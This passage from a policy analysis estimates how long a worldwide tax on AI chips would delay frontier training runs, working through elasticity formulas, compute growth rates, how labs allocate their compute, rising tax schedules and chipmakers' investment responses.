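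Because the formula is logarithmic, each additional dollar on the price of compute delays a run by less than the one before. At a given ε, raising the price from $1 to $2 causes the same delay as raising it from $2 to $4, or from $4 to $8. If doubling the price delays a run by five months, a ten-month delay requires quadrupling it, which means adding three times as much to the original price.

### From a tax rate to months

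Suppose every government taxes AI chips at 100 per cent of their value, and sellers pass three-quarters of the tax on to buyers. Suppose also that chips make up 60 per cent of the cost of compute, labs' ε is 0.8, and compute was growing 5-fold a year before the tax.

An accelerator that used to cost $40,000 now costs $70,000 including tax, a rise of 75 per cent. Because chips are 60 per cent of the cost of compute, the price of compute rises by 45 per cent, and m is 1.45. Raising 1.45 to the power of −0.8 gives 0.74, so labs have 26 per cent less compute than planned. The natural logarithm of 1.45 is 0.372, so the delay is 0.8 × 0.372 / 1.61, or 0.185 years. A run that would have started at the start of January 2032 begins in early March instead.

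Each of these inputs is uncertain. The next table changes one at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Delay (months) |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.2 |
| Sellers pass on the whole tax | 2.8 |
| Sellers pass on half of it | 1.6 |
| Chips are 50% of the cost of compute | 1.9 |
| ε is 0.3 | 0.8 |
| ε is 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Compute was growing 4-fold a year | 2.6 |
| Compute was growing 2.5-fold a year | 3.9 |

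The share of the cost that goes on chips has the least effect on the delay. It may well be lower than 60 per cent, since Epoch AI found that GPUs accounted for about half of the spending on large training runs, with the rest going on other hardware and energy. Using that share shortens the delay by about ten days. Fattorini and colleagues put energy at only 2 to 6 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model, so a chip tax could cost a lab far more than a large rise in its electricity bill.

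The assumption about ε matters most. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.5 increases the delay from less than a month to more than four. None of these changes alone brings the delay from a 100 per cent tax close to a year, but several together can. For example, an ε of 1.5, full pass-through and growth of only 2.5 times a year give a delay of a little over nine months.

The example also assumes that chipmakers can change their output. In a shortage like the one in 2026, the delay would be close to zero in the short run, even though compute cost 45 per cent more.

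### An earlier estimate of "only months"

The LessWrong forum post *Updating my AI timelines* predicted that regulation would delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years, down from the 20 its author had previously imagined. In December 2022, some readers discussed in the comments how regulation might cause such a delay, and one suggested that a tax on GPUs would have a straightforward effect.

Another participant asked what level of tax would delay AI by even one year. The respondent said it depended greatly on progress in algorithms, and thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance of controls so strict that the largest AI developers would have 99 per cent less effective compute than they would without them.

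According to a further comment, a worldwide 100 per cent surtax on GPUs and other AI chips would make "a difference of only months" to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, because effective compute was doubling more than once a year.

This estimate follows from the formula if ε is no higher than 1. If the surtax doubles the price of compute, the most it could do, and ε is 1, labs lose one doubling of compute. They need 12 months to regain it if compute doubles once a year, and less if it doubles more often. With an ε of 1.5, though, the delay would be 18 months at one doubling a year. The comment didn't mention elasticity, so its estimate seems to rest on the assumption that halving what a dollar buys would at most halve what labs bought.

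The delay depends on whether the growth rate refers to the largest training runs or to all the AI compute in the world. Someone asked which was meant and where the figure came from, but the discussion contains no answer. With the largest runs growing 5-fold a year, a doubling of price at an ε of 1 causes a delay of 5.2 months. The computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate the delay would be about nine months. Both are "only months", but the difference would matter to a government that hoped to use the time. The comment was also about when AI would reach a capability, which depends on better algorithms as well as on the size of the runs.

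If the much stricter controls left labs with 99 per cent less compute, and it kept growing 5-fold a year from that lower level, the formula implies that labs would be back where they started in only about 2.9 years. At an ε of 1, a tax would have to make compute 100 times as expensive to achieve the same cut. Such a large shock would probably also slow the growth itself, because a lab with so little compute would find it hard to earn or raise the money for more, so 2.9 years is best read as a lower limit.

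### What if compute grows more slowly?

These delays are short only if compute keeps growing about 5-fold a year, and there are good reasons to doubt that it will. If growth slows, a lab takes longer to make up the same shortfall, so the same tax causes a longer delay.

The supply of chips limits how fast training runs can grow. The computing power sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that training runs can grow faster than total computing power only by using a larger fraction of it, which can't continue indefinitely. Once labs can't increase that fraction further, their largest runs will grow only as fast as their total computing power.

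Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth. In this analysis, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, and it attributed the growth to three causes. Hardware speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Labs can't keep making their runs 50% longer every year, because a model that took three years to train would be out of date by the time it was ready. If runs had stayed the same length, training compute would have grown about 2.7-fold a year. That is close to the present growth in chip sales, so it looks plausible that training compute will grow about 2.5-fold a year once labs can't lengthen their runs or raise the training share of their compute any further.

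Nobody can be sure whether the slowdown has started. The 5-fold trend is an average since 2020, so it would barely change if growth had slowed in the past year. An Epoch AI summary from mid-2026 or later still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the trend had continued, somebody should have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026. But labs often keep the size of their runs secret, so someone may well have done it.

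The evidence on chip sales is also mixed. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in large numbers. There are also signs of faster growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

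Growth could also slow because each expansion takes longer than the one before. Epoch AI used figures from mid-2025 to analyse lead times, the time between planning a project to build a new AI model and deploying the model. A lab that rents a few hundred GPUs can start almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five years. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

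Longer lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. Epoch expects them to pay for a smaller step, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next one. If each step takes longer, they wait longer before committing more money. Epoch applied this to OpenAI, which it thought had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

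Growth from $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2035 would average about 1.5 times a year in dollars, instead of 2.2. Growth in operations also includes improving price-performance, and would fall from about 3.3 times a year to about 2.3. Doubling the price at an ε of 1 would then delay training runs by about 10 months instead of 7.

Epoch's argument is reasonable, but the size of the effect is a guess. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though similar projects typically take one to two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have all the money. Epoch accepts that a tenfold increase in compute might add only four months. It also says labs could keep growing their training runs 5-fold a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of their compute for training. Epoch wrote this in 2025, so that period should end in 2026 or 2027. Governments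 have yet to propose a chip tax, so one could not have much effect before then. A forecast for such a tax should therefore probably use a growth rate below 5-fold a year.

The next table shows how this affects the delay, in months. It uses the worked example's assumptions, with an ε of 0.8, chips at 60 per cent of the cost of compute and sellers passing on three-quarters of the tax.

| Tax rate | Price multiplier (m) | Compute grows 5-fold a year | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Budgets stay flat |
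|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.11 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1.23 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 100% | 1.45 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| 400% | 2.80 | 6.1 | 11 | 25 |
| 1,000% | 5.50 | 10 | 18 | 41 |

The figures for 400 and 1,000 per cent are much less reliable than the others, because ε might be well above 0.8 at such high prices. A 25 per cent tax, the rate the United States now charges on some advanced chips, would delay frontier runs by about a month or less while budgets are growing, even if every country collected it with no exemptions.

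The delay from a tax depends on why growth slows, as well as by how much. Suppose growth falls to 2.5 times a year because chip factories can't expand any faster. A 100 per cent tax would then come mostly out of sellers' profits. If the supply elasticity is 0.2 and the elasticity of demand for chips is 0.5, the tax reduces chip sales by about 9 per cent and delays runs by 1.3 months. If factories could make any number of chips at the same cost, the same tax would reduce sales by 29 per cent and delay runs by 4.5 months.

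Now suppose growth slows because labs and their investors run out of new money. Budgets stop growing, ε is 1, and cheaper chips are the only remaining source of growth. If sellers pass on all of a 100 per cent tax, the price of compute rises by 60 per cent and runs happen about 14 months late. That is more than ten times the delay the same tax would cause if factory capacity were the limit.

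## Could labs keep their largest runs on schedule with fewer new chips?

The delay formula assumes that a lab with 30 per cent less compute than planned must make its largest training run 30 per cent smaller. But the largest run takes only a small part of a lab's compute, so the lab could cut other work instead. It could also spread the run over more months, or use chips it had before the tax began. However, the largest runs need huge numbers of the newest chips, so a shortage of new chips might affect them first.

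### How labs divide their compute

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least 66 per cent of that went on training, research and the company's own use of its models, at most 27 per cent on serving paying customers, and at most 7 per cent on free access to Claude. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, and gave R&D a larger share in 2024.

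Labs spend most of their R&D compute on work other than the final training run, which produces the model they release. They also test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models that they never publish. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are smaller Chinese companies, and their figures combine R&D spending from stock market filings with rough estimates of what each final run cost. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's training total comes from a single model, whose compute could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

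If Anthropic divides its R&D compute as OpenAI did in 2024, the final training runs for all the models it releases take 6 or 7 per cent of its total compute, so the largest run takes less. But Anthropic hasn't published its own share, and OpenAI's may have changed in the two years since.

### Cutting everything else

Suppose a lab plans to use a tenth of its compute for its largest run, and a tax leaves it with 30 per cent less compute than planned. It then has 70 units for every 100 it planned. The run still needs 10, which leaves 60 for everything else instead of 90. If the lab cuts its other uses by a third, it can train the model at full size and on time.

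The next table applies this to a lab that divides its compute roughly as Anthropic does.

| Use of compute | Plan | Equal cuts | Largest run protected | Run and paying customers protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Paying customers | 27 | 19 | 18 | 27 |
| Free users | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Other research and internal use | 56 | 39 | 37 | 29 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

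Turning away paying customers would be very expensive. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers. Cutting that service by a third would have saved $0.8 billion and could have cost up to $5.4 billion in sales. The real loss would be smaller, because the company could raise its prices or turn away its least profitable customers first. A lab would probably still prefer the option in the last column, which cuts other research by almost half.

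These cuts are easier to accept when a lab is growing quickly. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If its compute grew at the same rate, a third less than planned would still be about 2.7 times the previous year's amount. The lab could keep all its existing work running, but it would disappoint customers and researchers who expected more. Serving models also takes less compute than it used to. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

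Labs have already rationed compute in both areas. In March 2026 Anthropic made subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster during peak weekday hours, as CNAS reports, but left their weekly limits unchanged. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had to limit the use of its products and hold back new features and models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company's most intense internal conversations were about how to divide compute between teams.

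None of these cases shows that a lab protected its largest run. CNAS lists training smaller models as one way a lab might cope with a shortage, and the models Altman said OpenAI was holding back may have included large ones. Labs do have a strong reason to keep training new models. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But a lab could also release new models by improving its existing ones or training smaller ones.

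Cutting experiments might delay the run even if the lab has enough chips for it. Researchers use small experiments to decide what is worth trying at full scale, and with half as many they may not be ready on the planned date. MiniMax's 22.6 per cent suggests that a lab can manage with fewer experiments for each final run. But Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier can learn what works from the leaders, an option the leaders don't have. That may not explain MiniMax's share, though, because Z.ai is also behind the frontier and its share is close to OpenAI's.

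A big run also takes up a larger share of a lab's chips while it lasts than its yearly average suggests. A run that uses a tenth of a year's compute might occupy 40 per cent of the chips for three months. If the lab in the table had 30 per cent fewer chips, that run would leave it with 30 units during those months, but its paying and free users need 34. The lab would have to stop all other research and still turn some users away. Running on half as many chips for six months would be much less disruptive.

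### Longer training runs

A lab can make up for missing chips by running the ones it has for longer. With 30 per cent fewer chips, a run planned for 90 days takes 129, so it starts on schedule but finishes 39 days late. If the lab waited until it had the planned number of chips, it would start and finish about 81 days late, assuming its compute was growing fivefold a year. So it should usually start on time and accept a longer run.

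There is a limit to how far this can go. Suppose a lab wants to finish a model by a fixed date, its computing power grows at a continuous rate g, and it must use the same chips throughout the run. Starting earlier gives it more time but fewer chips. A run that lasts L years then performs an amount of computation proportional to

L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g.

The best length for a training run is about 7.5 months if computing power grows fivefold a year, and about 13 months if it grows 2.5-fold. Better algorithms shorten both, because a lab that starts early also commits itself to older methods. Labs could train for longer by adding chips or changing their methods partway through, but with diminishing returns.

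Training runs have been getting about 50 per cent longer each year. At that rate, a three-month run would reach the 7.5-month limit in a little over two years. A lab that stretches its run by 43 per cent to make up for a tax uses up about ten months of that growth at once. A one-time price increase doesn't raise the limit, so the lab can't make up for the tax this way again on later runs.

### Chips bought before the tax

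A tax collected at manufacture or import doesn't apply to chips already in data centres. If cumulative purchases grow 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires old chips, taxed chips make up 60 per cent of the stock after one year (1 − 1/2.5) and 84 per cent after two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that rate, the taxed share would be 67 per cent after one year and 89 per cent after two.

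The table shows the effect on a lab that had planned to grow its chip stock 2.5-fold a year but buys 20 per cent fewer new chips because of the tax.

| Time since the tax began | Planned stock bought since then | Shortfall in total compute | Delay if the run shrinks in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60% | 12% | 1.7 months |
| 2 years | 84% | 17% | 2.4 months |
| 3 years | 94% | 19% | 2.7 months |
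| Long run | nearly all | 20% | 2.9 months |

The effect is probably slower still, because chips take time to install. If data centres take three months to install new chips, about half of the operating chips are taxed after a year, instead of 60 per cent.

Untaxed chips will still be running, and frontier labs can try to outbid other users for them, although rents rise when compute is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute used less than half of the world's operating total at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent. If their share was 20 per cent and the world total fell 12 per cent below plan, they could keep all their planned compute by raising their share to about 23 per cent.

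In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that its rival xAI had used for its own models. It has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s and, together with part of a newer site, costs Anthropic up to $15 billion a year. Google could instead give more of its own chips to its AI lab, Google DeepMind, which probably uses less than half of the company's AI computing power. The extra chips would have to come from cloud customers or other Google products.

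### Buying early and keeping old chips

Companies might also rush to buy chips before a tax starts. The Atlantic Council article noted in 2025 that American imports of processors and printed circuit assemblies had surged, partly because companies wanted to get ahead of tariffs. AI demand was also rising, and the article doesn't give each cause's share of the increase.

A tariff is also easier to avoid this way than a worldwide tax, because importers can move finished chips across the border before it takes effect. To avoid a tax charged at the factory, manufacturers would have to make the chips sooner, and in a shortage like the one in 2026 they couldn't make many more. Labs could still compete for the chips available before the deadline, but any extra chips one lab got would mostly come from other buyers' orders.

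Stockpiling chips without a data centre to put them in is a poor investment, because newer chips soon offer more performance for the same money. If price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year, a lab that buys chips early to avoid a 25 per cent tax has to start using them within about seven months. Beyond that, waiting and paying the tax on newer chips would have been better value. For a 100 per cent tax, the limit is about 21 months. Both figures assume that buyers would have paid the whole tax, and they leave out interest and storage. A lab with space ready could use the chips immediately, so announcing a tax in advance might bring some training runs forward.

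Keeping old chips for longer is easier. Meta plans to extend the life of some older data centres because of the memory shortage, according to CNAS, and said that "new server procurement cannot keep pace with demand growth in the near term." A tax would give other companies a similar incentive. But keeping old chips adds little computing power while the stock is growing quickly. If cumulative purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3 per cent of the total. Old chips also take up space and electricity that newer chips could use more efficiently.

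### Why the largest run might suffer first

Old chips are more useful for serving customers and running small experiments than for training the largest model. In a large training run, thousands of chips must exchange results constantly, so labs prefer to put many similar chips close together with fast connections. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that larger sites make it easier to train more capable models.

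A tax on new purchases would apply mostly to the newest chips. By January 2026, Nvidia's B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the older H100 less than 10 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Suppose a lab has the equivalent of 1 million H100s and plans to add another 1.5 million within a year, all at a new site for its next big run. If it bought 20 per cent fewer, its total compute would be 12 per cent below plan, but a run that needed the whole new site would shrink by 20 per cent.

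The largest known training run would fit easily in the largest known data centre, Colossus 2, even if a tax had made that site 20 per cent smaller. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run's 5 × 10^26 operations would take the equivalent of about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

Future runs might be too large for a single site. If training compute grew fivefold a year from that run in July 2025, a frontier run in mid-2027 would need the equivalent of about 4 million H100s for 90 days. That is more than Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have in January 2028. A lab would have to link several sites, train for longer or accept a smaller model.

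Moving other work to older chips would help labs keep their largest runs on schedule. Anthropic has software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at several cloud companies (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A lab with such software can serve more customers on older chips and keep the newest for training. Some training may not need the newest site either. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. A lab can probably spread those attempts across several sites more easily than the rest of training.

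### The first year and later years

In the first year of a moderate tax, labs will probably keep their largest runs close to schedule. Many of their chips will be untaxed, and the largest run uses a small enough share of a lab's chips that the lab can make up the shortfall by taking chips from other work. Labs can also let the run take slightly longer. The main exception is a lab that was about to fill a new site with taxed chips, whose run might finish several weeks late.

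This protection is likely to weaken after two or three years, partly because labs were already going to use the same spare capacity to keep growing their largest runs. Suppose a lab's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its largest run grows fivefold, so the run's share of the total doubles every year. If that share starts at 10 per cent and can't exceed 50 per cent, the lab reaches the limit after 2.3 years without a tax. A tax that cuts total compute by 30 per cent raises the starting share to 14 per cent, so the run stays on schedule for only 1.8 years before reaching the limit. From 2.3 years onward, when the run would have been at the limit even without the tax, it is 30 per cent smaller than it would have been, which is a delay of about 4.7 months.

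The 50 per cent limit is a guess, and a lab that serves many customers might stop well below it. It is therefore reasonable to assume that, for runs more than about two years after a tax begins, the largest run shrinks about as much as the lab's total compute. It could shrink more if labs need very large new sites for every frontier run by then.

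## Would a tax that rises over time slow growth rather than shift it once?

The delay formula implies that a chip tax at a constant percentage delays every training run by the same amount of time, as long as demand and supply otherwise grow as before. The delay keeps growing only if the tax rate rises every year or the tax reduces the investment that makes compute grow.

Suppose a lab would have 1 unit of compute in the first year, then 5, 25 and 125. The 100 per cent tax in the earlier worked example leaves it with 26 per cent less than planned, so it has 0.74 units, then 3.7, 19 and 93. Each figure is still about five times the one before. If the tax gets heavier, so that the price multiplier m grows by a factor of q each year, the lab's compute grows by a factor of

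G / q^ε

each year instead of G. With a constant rate q is 1, and growth doesn't change.

### Raising the percentage every year

To cancel the 49 per cent annual gain in price-performance, a tax has to raise the ratio of the taxed price to the untaxed price by 49 per cent a year. Starting from no tax, the rate would have to reach 49 per cent after one year, 122 per cent after two and 231 per cent after three.

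Compute would still grow under this schedule, because labs' budgets are growing. If chips were the whole cost of compute and ε were 1, growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.4. With chips at 60 per cent of the cost, the slowdown would be smaller at first, and a run after three years would be about 6.5 months late.

The table compares this schedule with two more ambitious ones. The last two columns assume that ε is 1, pass-through is full and chips make up 60 per cent of the cost of compute.

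| Years after the start | Tax that stops chips getting cheaper | Tax that cuts compute growth from 5 to 2.5 times a year | Tax that stops compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 170% | 670% |
| 2 | 122% | 500% | 4,000% |
| 3 | 231% | 1,200% | 21,000% |
| 5 | 634% | 5,200% | 520,000% |

Growth stops only if m rises fivefold every year, and no government could collect the taxes in the last column. Limiting the number of chips would be a more direct way to stop growth.

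If the tax rate rises by the same number of percentage points each year, compute grows more slowly at first and then returns almost to its old pace, because each increase raises the chip's price by a smaller percentage. If the rate rises by 25 points a year, a chip with an untaxed price of $100 goes from $100 to $125 in the first year, an increase of 25 per cent. In the tenth year it goes from $325 to $350, an increase of less than 8 per cent.

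### A fixed charge per unit of performance

As the first section explained, a fixed charge on performance becomes a higher percentage tax as chips get cheaper. Suppose a unit of performance costs $4 and the government charges another $4. Buyers pay $8 at first, and they will never pay less than $4, however cheap chips become. After three years the untaxed price has fallen to about $1.21 and buyers pay $5.21, which is 4.3 times the untaxed price.

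| Years after the start | Chip price multiplier | Delay if m equals that multiplier and ε = 1 | Delay if chips are 60% of the cost and ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 4.3 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 8.3 | 16 months | 10 months |

Both delay columns assume full pass-through and fivefold annual growth without the tax. In the long run, the charge cancels almost all hardware progress, and at an ε of 1 each further year adds about three months to the delay. A smaller charge follows the same pattern more slowly. For example, a charge might rise from 25 per cent of the chip price at the start to 184 per cent after five years.

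Legislators couldn't know in advance how fast the tax rate would climb. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for the annual gain in price-performance runs from 36 to 66 per cent, so a tax that began at 100 per cent of the untaxed price could be anywhere from about 470 to 1,260 per cent of it after five years. The rate would climb more slowly if the law didn't adjust for inflation, because price-performance improved by only 45 per cent a year in nominal dollars.

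A tax on peak speed would encourage designers to make chips that have a lower peak but stay busy more of the time. Useful performance would then grow faster than taxed performance, which would remove part of the automatic increase.

American tariffs used to change in a similar way. Irwin (1996), in *Changes in U.S. Tariffs*, found that for much of the century after the Civil War, roughly two-thirds of dutiable imports carried specific duties, which are fixed charges per unit. A 10 per cent fall in import prices raised the average tariff by about 6 per cent, say from 30 per cent of an import's value to 31.8 per cent. Prices plunged in the early 1920s and early 1930s, and the average tariff jumped both times. Rising prices lowered it and account for about three-quarters of its fall after the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930. A fixed charge can therefore end up far from its original percentage of the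 price. On chips, that percentage would rise much faster, because the price of computing performance falls by about a third every year.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that a percentage tax on purchases of data-centre compute may be more natural than a charge per hour, since compute varies in value. That is reasonable if the aim is revenue, but a percentage tax would need scheduled increases to produce a growing delay, while a performance charge would not.

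### Do chipmakers build less when they earn less?

Even a constant tax could slow growth if it led chipmakers to build fewer factories. Albrecht makes this objection in Economic Forces, arguing that a compute tax discourages the investments that make AI cheaper over time.

Memory makers' investment follows prices. They cut spending on new factories in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money on memory, according to CNAS. In 2026 the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya raised its prices by more than 70 per cent in one quarter, and its gross margin reached 79.5 per cent. It plans to invest $6.2 billion in 2027, about four times its 2026 budget (James 2026, *Nanya to quadruple capital spending to $6.2 billion in 2027*). The Chinese producer CXMT, whose share of the DRAM market rose from 3 to 8 per cent in a year, plans to raise $4.1 billion by selling stock to pay for more production lines, according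 to The Korea Herald's *Memory giants race to expand AI chip capacity*.

Samsung's plans give a rough idea of how strongly investment responds to price. Bank of America's estimates, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Samsung to Triple DRAM Capital Expenditure Amid Rising AI Demand*, imply that the company's spending on DRAM production will double from about $20 billion in 2025 to $40 billion in 2027. Contract prices for server DRAM rose about 64 per cent in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected a further 270 per cent in 2026, according to UDN's *記憶體價格狂飆 集邦：2027年恐吃掉CSP近7成資本支出*. Together those increases would raise the price about sixfold, so a doubling of spending implies an elasticity of investment of about 0.4. The elasticity would probably be higher for a permanent tax, because Samsung may expect today's prices to fall back.

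Suppose sellers pass on three-quarters of a 100 per cent tax, so that they receive 12.5 per cent less per chip. If memory prices fell by the same percentage, an elasticity of 0.4 would imply about 5 per cent less investment. DRAM output that would have grown by 20 per cent a year would grow by 19 per cent, and after five years it would be about 4 per cent lower than without the tax.

The effect is larger if sellers absorb the whole tax. Investment then falls by about a quarter, output grows by 15 per cent a year, and after five years output is 19 per cent lower than it would have been without the tax. If training compute were also 19 per cent lower, and would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, training runs would be about three months late. AI companies could shorten that delay by buying memory that would otherwise have gone into phones and laptops.

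Whether the tax slows growth permanently depends on how chipmakers pay for their factories. A company that can invest only its own profits expands more slowly for as long as the tax takes part of them. A company that can raise outside money keeps building until the return on another factory just covers the cost of that money. The tax makes this second company stop at a smaller size, but its growth then returns to the old rate. The large memory makers look more like the second company. SK Hynix, for example, raised $26.5 billion from its Nasdaq listing and plans to spend it on new capacity.

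A similar argument applies to the research that improves chips. In *GATE*, hardware efficiency H grows at the rate

θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ,

where I is spending on hardware research, θ sets how productive that research is, λ sets how strongly progress responds to the spending, and φ sets how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Suppose a tax reduces research spending by 20 per cent and λ is 0.5. Progress then slows at first from 49 to about 43 per cent a year. If φ is positive, the slowdown wears off, because chips that have fallen behind have easier improvements left to make. Long-run progress depends on how fast research spending grows, so a one-time cut in that spending delays better chips but doesn't slow progress permanently.

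### Would demand or subsidies restore the investment?

Supporters of the chip industry might reply that strong demand will lead companies to build the factories anyway. SK Hynix plans to double its capacity within five years, and Chey Tae-won, chairman of its parent group, said every customer considers this too little.

Growing demand isn't enough to answer the objection, because demand would also have grown without the tax, and chipmakers would have kept more of the money. Growing demand protects investment only if something other than money limits construction.

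Factory construction, rather than money, currently limits growth in DRAM production. Bank of America expects Samsung to spend $89.4 billion on DRAM production in 2025–27, compared with $32 billion in 2020–22, yet it expects growth in Samsung's shipments to slow from 29.6 to 21.6 per cent. More of the spending now goes on buildings and utilities, and a new factory takes over three years to build instead of about 18 months. A tax that took a modest share of memory makers' profits would therefore change little before about 2029. It could matter more after that, since companies are now deciding which factories will open in the 2030s.

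Government money could restore investment more directly. The South Korean government is backing a $590 billion expansion by Samsung and SK Hynix, according to The Decoder's *Samsung and SK Hynix plan $590 billion chip investment*. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided more than $50 billion for chip factories, research and training (Fortune, 2025). Micron expects up to $20 billion in American subsidies and tax incentives. On the earlier estimates, a worldwide 100 per cent chip tax would collect $250–305 billion in its first year. Governments could easily afford to return enough of that to chipmakers to cancel the tax's effect on factory investment.

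Countries that make chips would have a strong reason to subsidize them, even if they had agreed to the tax. An agreement meant to slow the growth of compute would therefore need to limit subsidies as well as set a tax rate.

### Reinvested profits at AI labs

A constant tax can also slow the growth of a lab that pays for next year's compute out of this year's revenue. Suppose each unit of compute costs $1 and earns $2, all of which the lab spends on compute the following year. Without a tax, its compute doubles every year. If a tax raises the price to $1.25, its compute grows only 1.6-fold a year. After five years, a lab that started with 1 unit has 10.5 units instead of 32, which puts it about 19 months behind where it would have been without the tax.

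This example exaggerates the slowdown because it assumes that a unit of compute always earns $2. If a worldwide tax leaves every lab with less compute, AI services become scarcer and customers pay more for them. If the elasticity of demand for those services is 2, labs have 20 per cent less compute in the first year, 28 per cent less in the second, and eventually 36 per cent less. Their compute then grows at the old rate. If the elasticity is 1, scarcity doesn't change their total revenue, so the shortfall stays at 20 per cent.

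Reinvestment therefore makes the delay grow for several years, but it slows growth permanently only if revenue rises in proportion to compute. Outside investors can weaken the effect by replacing lost revenue, but they could also strengthen it if the lab's slower growth led them to lend or invest less.

### Would companies believe the schedule?

The recent history of American chip tariffs gives companies little reason to trust announced rates. President Trump said in February 2025 that he planned to impose 25 per cent chip tariffs by April, according to CNN's *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips* (2026). In August he threatened 100 per cent. The duty that took effect in January 2026 was 25 per cent and exempted American data centres. He has postponed a separate tariff on Chinese chips until June 2027, according to The Daily Star's *Trump places 25% tariff on key AI chips*. A company that rushed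 to buy data-centre chips because of the 100 per cent threat would so far have saved nothing in tax.

Trump administration officials have also considered phasing in the wider chip tariffs, but that plan was at an early stage and could change (Oladimeji, 2026, *Trump Admin Considers Semiconductor Tariffs On Data Center Servers*). The tariffs are an imperfect guide to a tax meant to delay training runs, because they are meant to make companies build factories in the United States.

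A long schedule of tax increases would also have to survive elections. Leddy, a reporter for Thomson Reuters, found that Democrats had made several proposals to tax AI, while a PwC tax expert was "not hearing anything" from Republicans. Companies would reasonably expect a Republican Congress to repeal a Democratic tax before it reached 231 per cent.

A charge on chip performance might be more credible because it needs only one vote. Specific duties, which are fixed amounts per unit, stayed in the American tariff code for generations, but their real burden usually fell as prices rose. The burden of a chip charge would rise every year, giving companies a growing reason to lobby against it.

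### Buying before the rate goes up

If companies believed the tax would rise as scheduled, many would buy chips sooner. A lab normally has a reason to wait, because performance that costs $100 today will cost about $67 next year. If the tax will bring next year's price back up to $100, waiting saves nothing. Chips bought today also keep their value, because later buyers will pay the tax. With interest at 10 per cent, owning $100 of chips for a year costs about $43 in interest and lost value without the tax, and only about $10 with it.

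If buyers believe the tax schedule, demand for compute could therefore rise in its first year and again before each later tax increase. While chip factories are at full capacity, this would mainly raise chip prices.

Economists have found a related problem with taxes on oil and other finite resources. In *Growth and non-renewable resources*, Groth and Schou (2007) explain that the speed of extraction depends on how a percentage tax changes over time, not on its level. Owners who expect the tax to fall leave more in the ground for later. By the same logic, a rising tax encourages them to sell sooner. Groth and Schou build on the work of Peter Sinclair, who titled a 1992 paper "High Does Nothing and Rising Is Worse". "High does nothing" doesn't apply to chips, however. A high constant tax can reduce the total number of chips, because a chip factory can't save this month's unused capacity the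 way an oil company can save unsold oil for next year.

A rising tax would encourage labs to buy chips early but discourage chipmakers from building factories. A factory approved today may open in three years, when the tax would reach 231 per cent under the schedule that cancels chip progress, and its owner would have to recover the cost under even higher rates. A chipmaker that expected the schedule to last might not build it. If companies expect repeal, labs have less reason to buy early and chipmakers have less reason to cancel factories. The tax would then reduce purchases only as each increase arrived, and more factories would be ready to supply labs if a later government repealed it.

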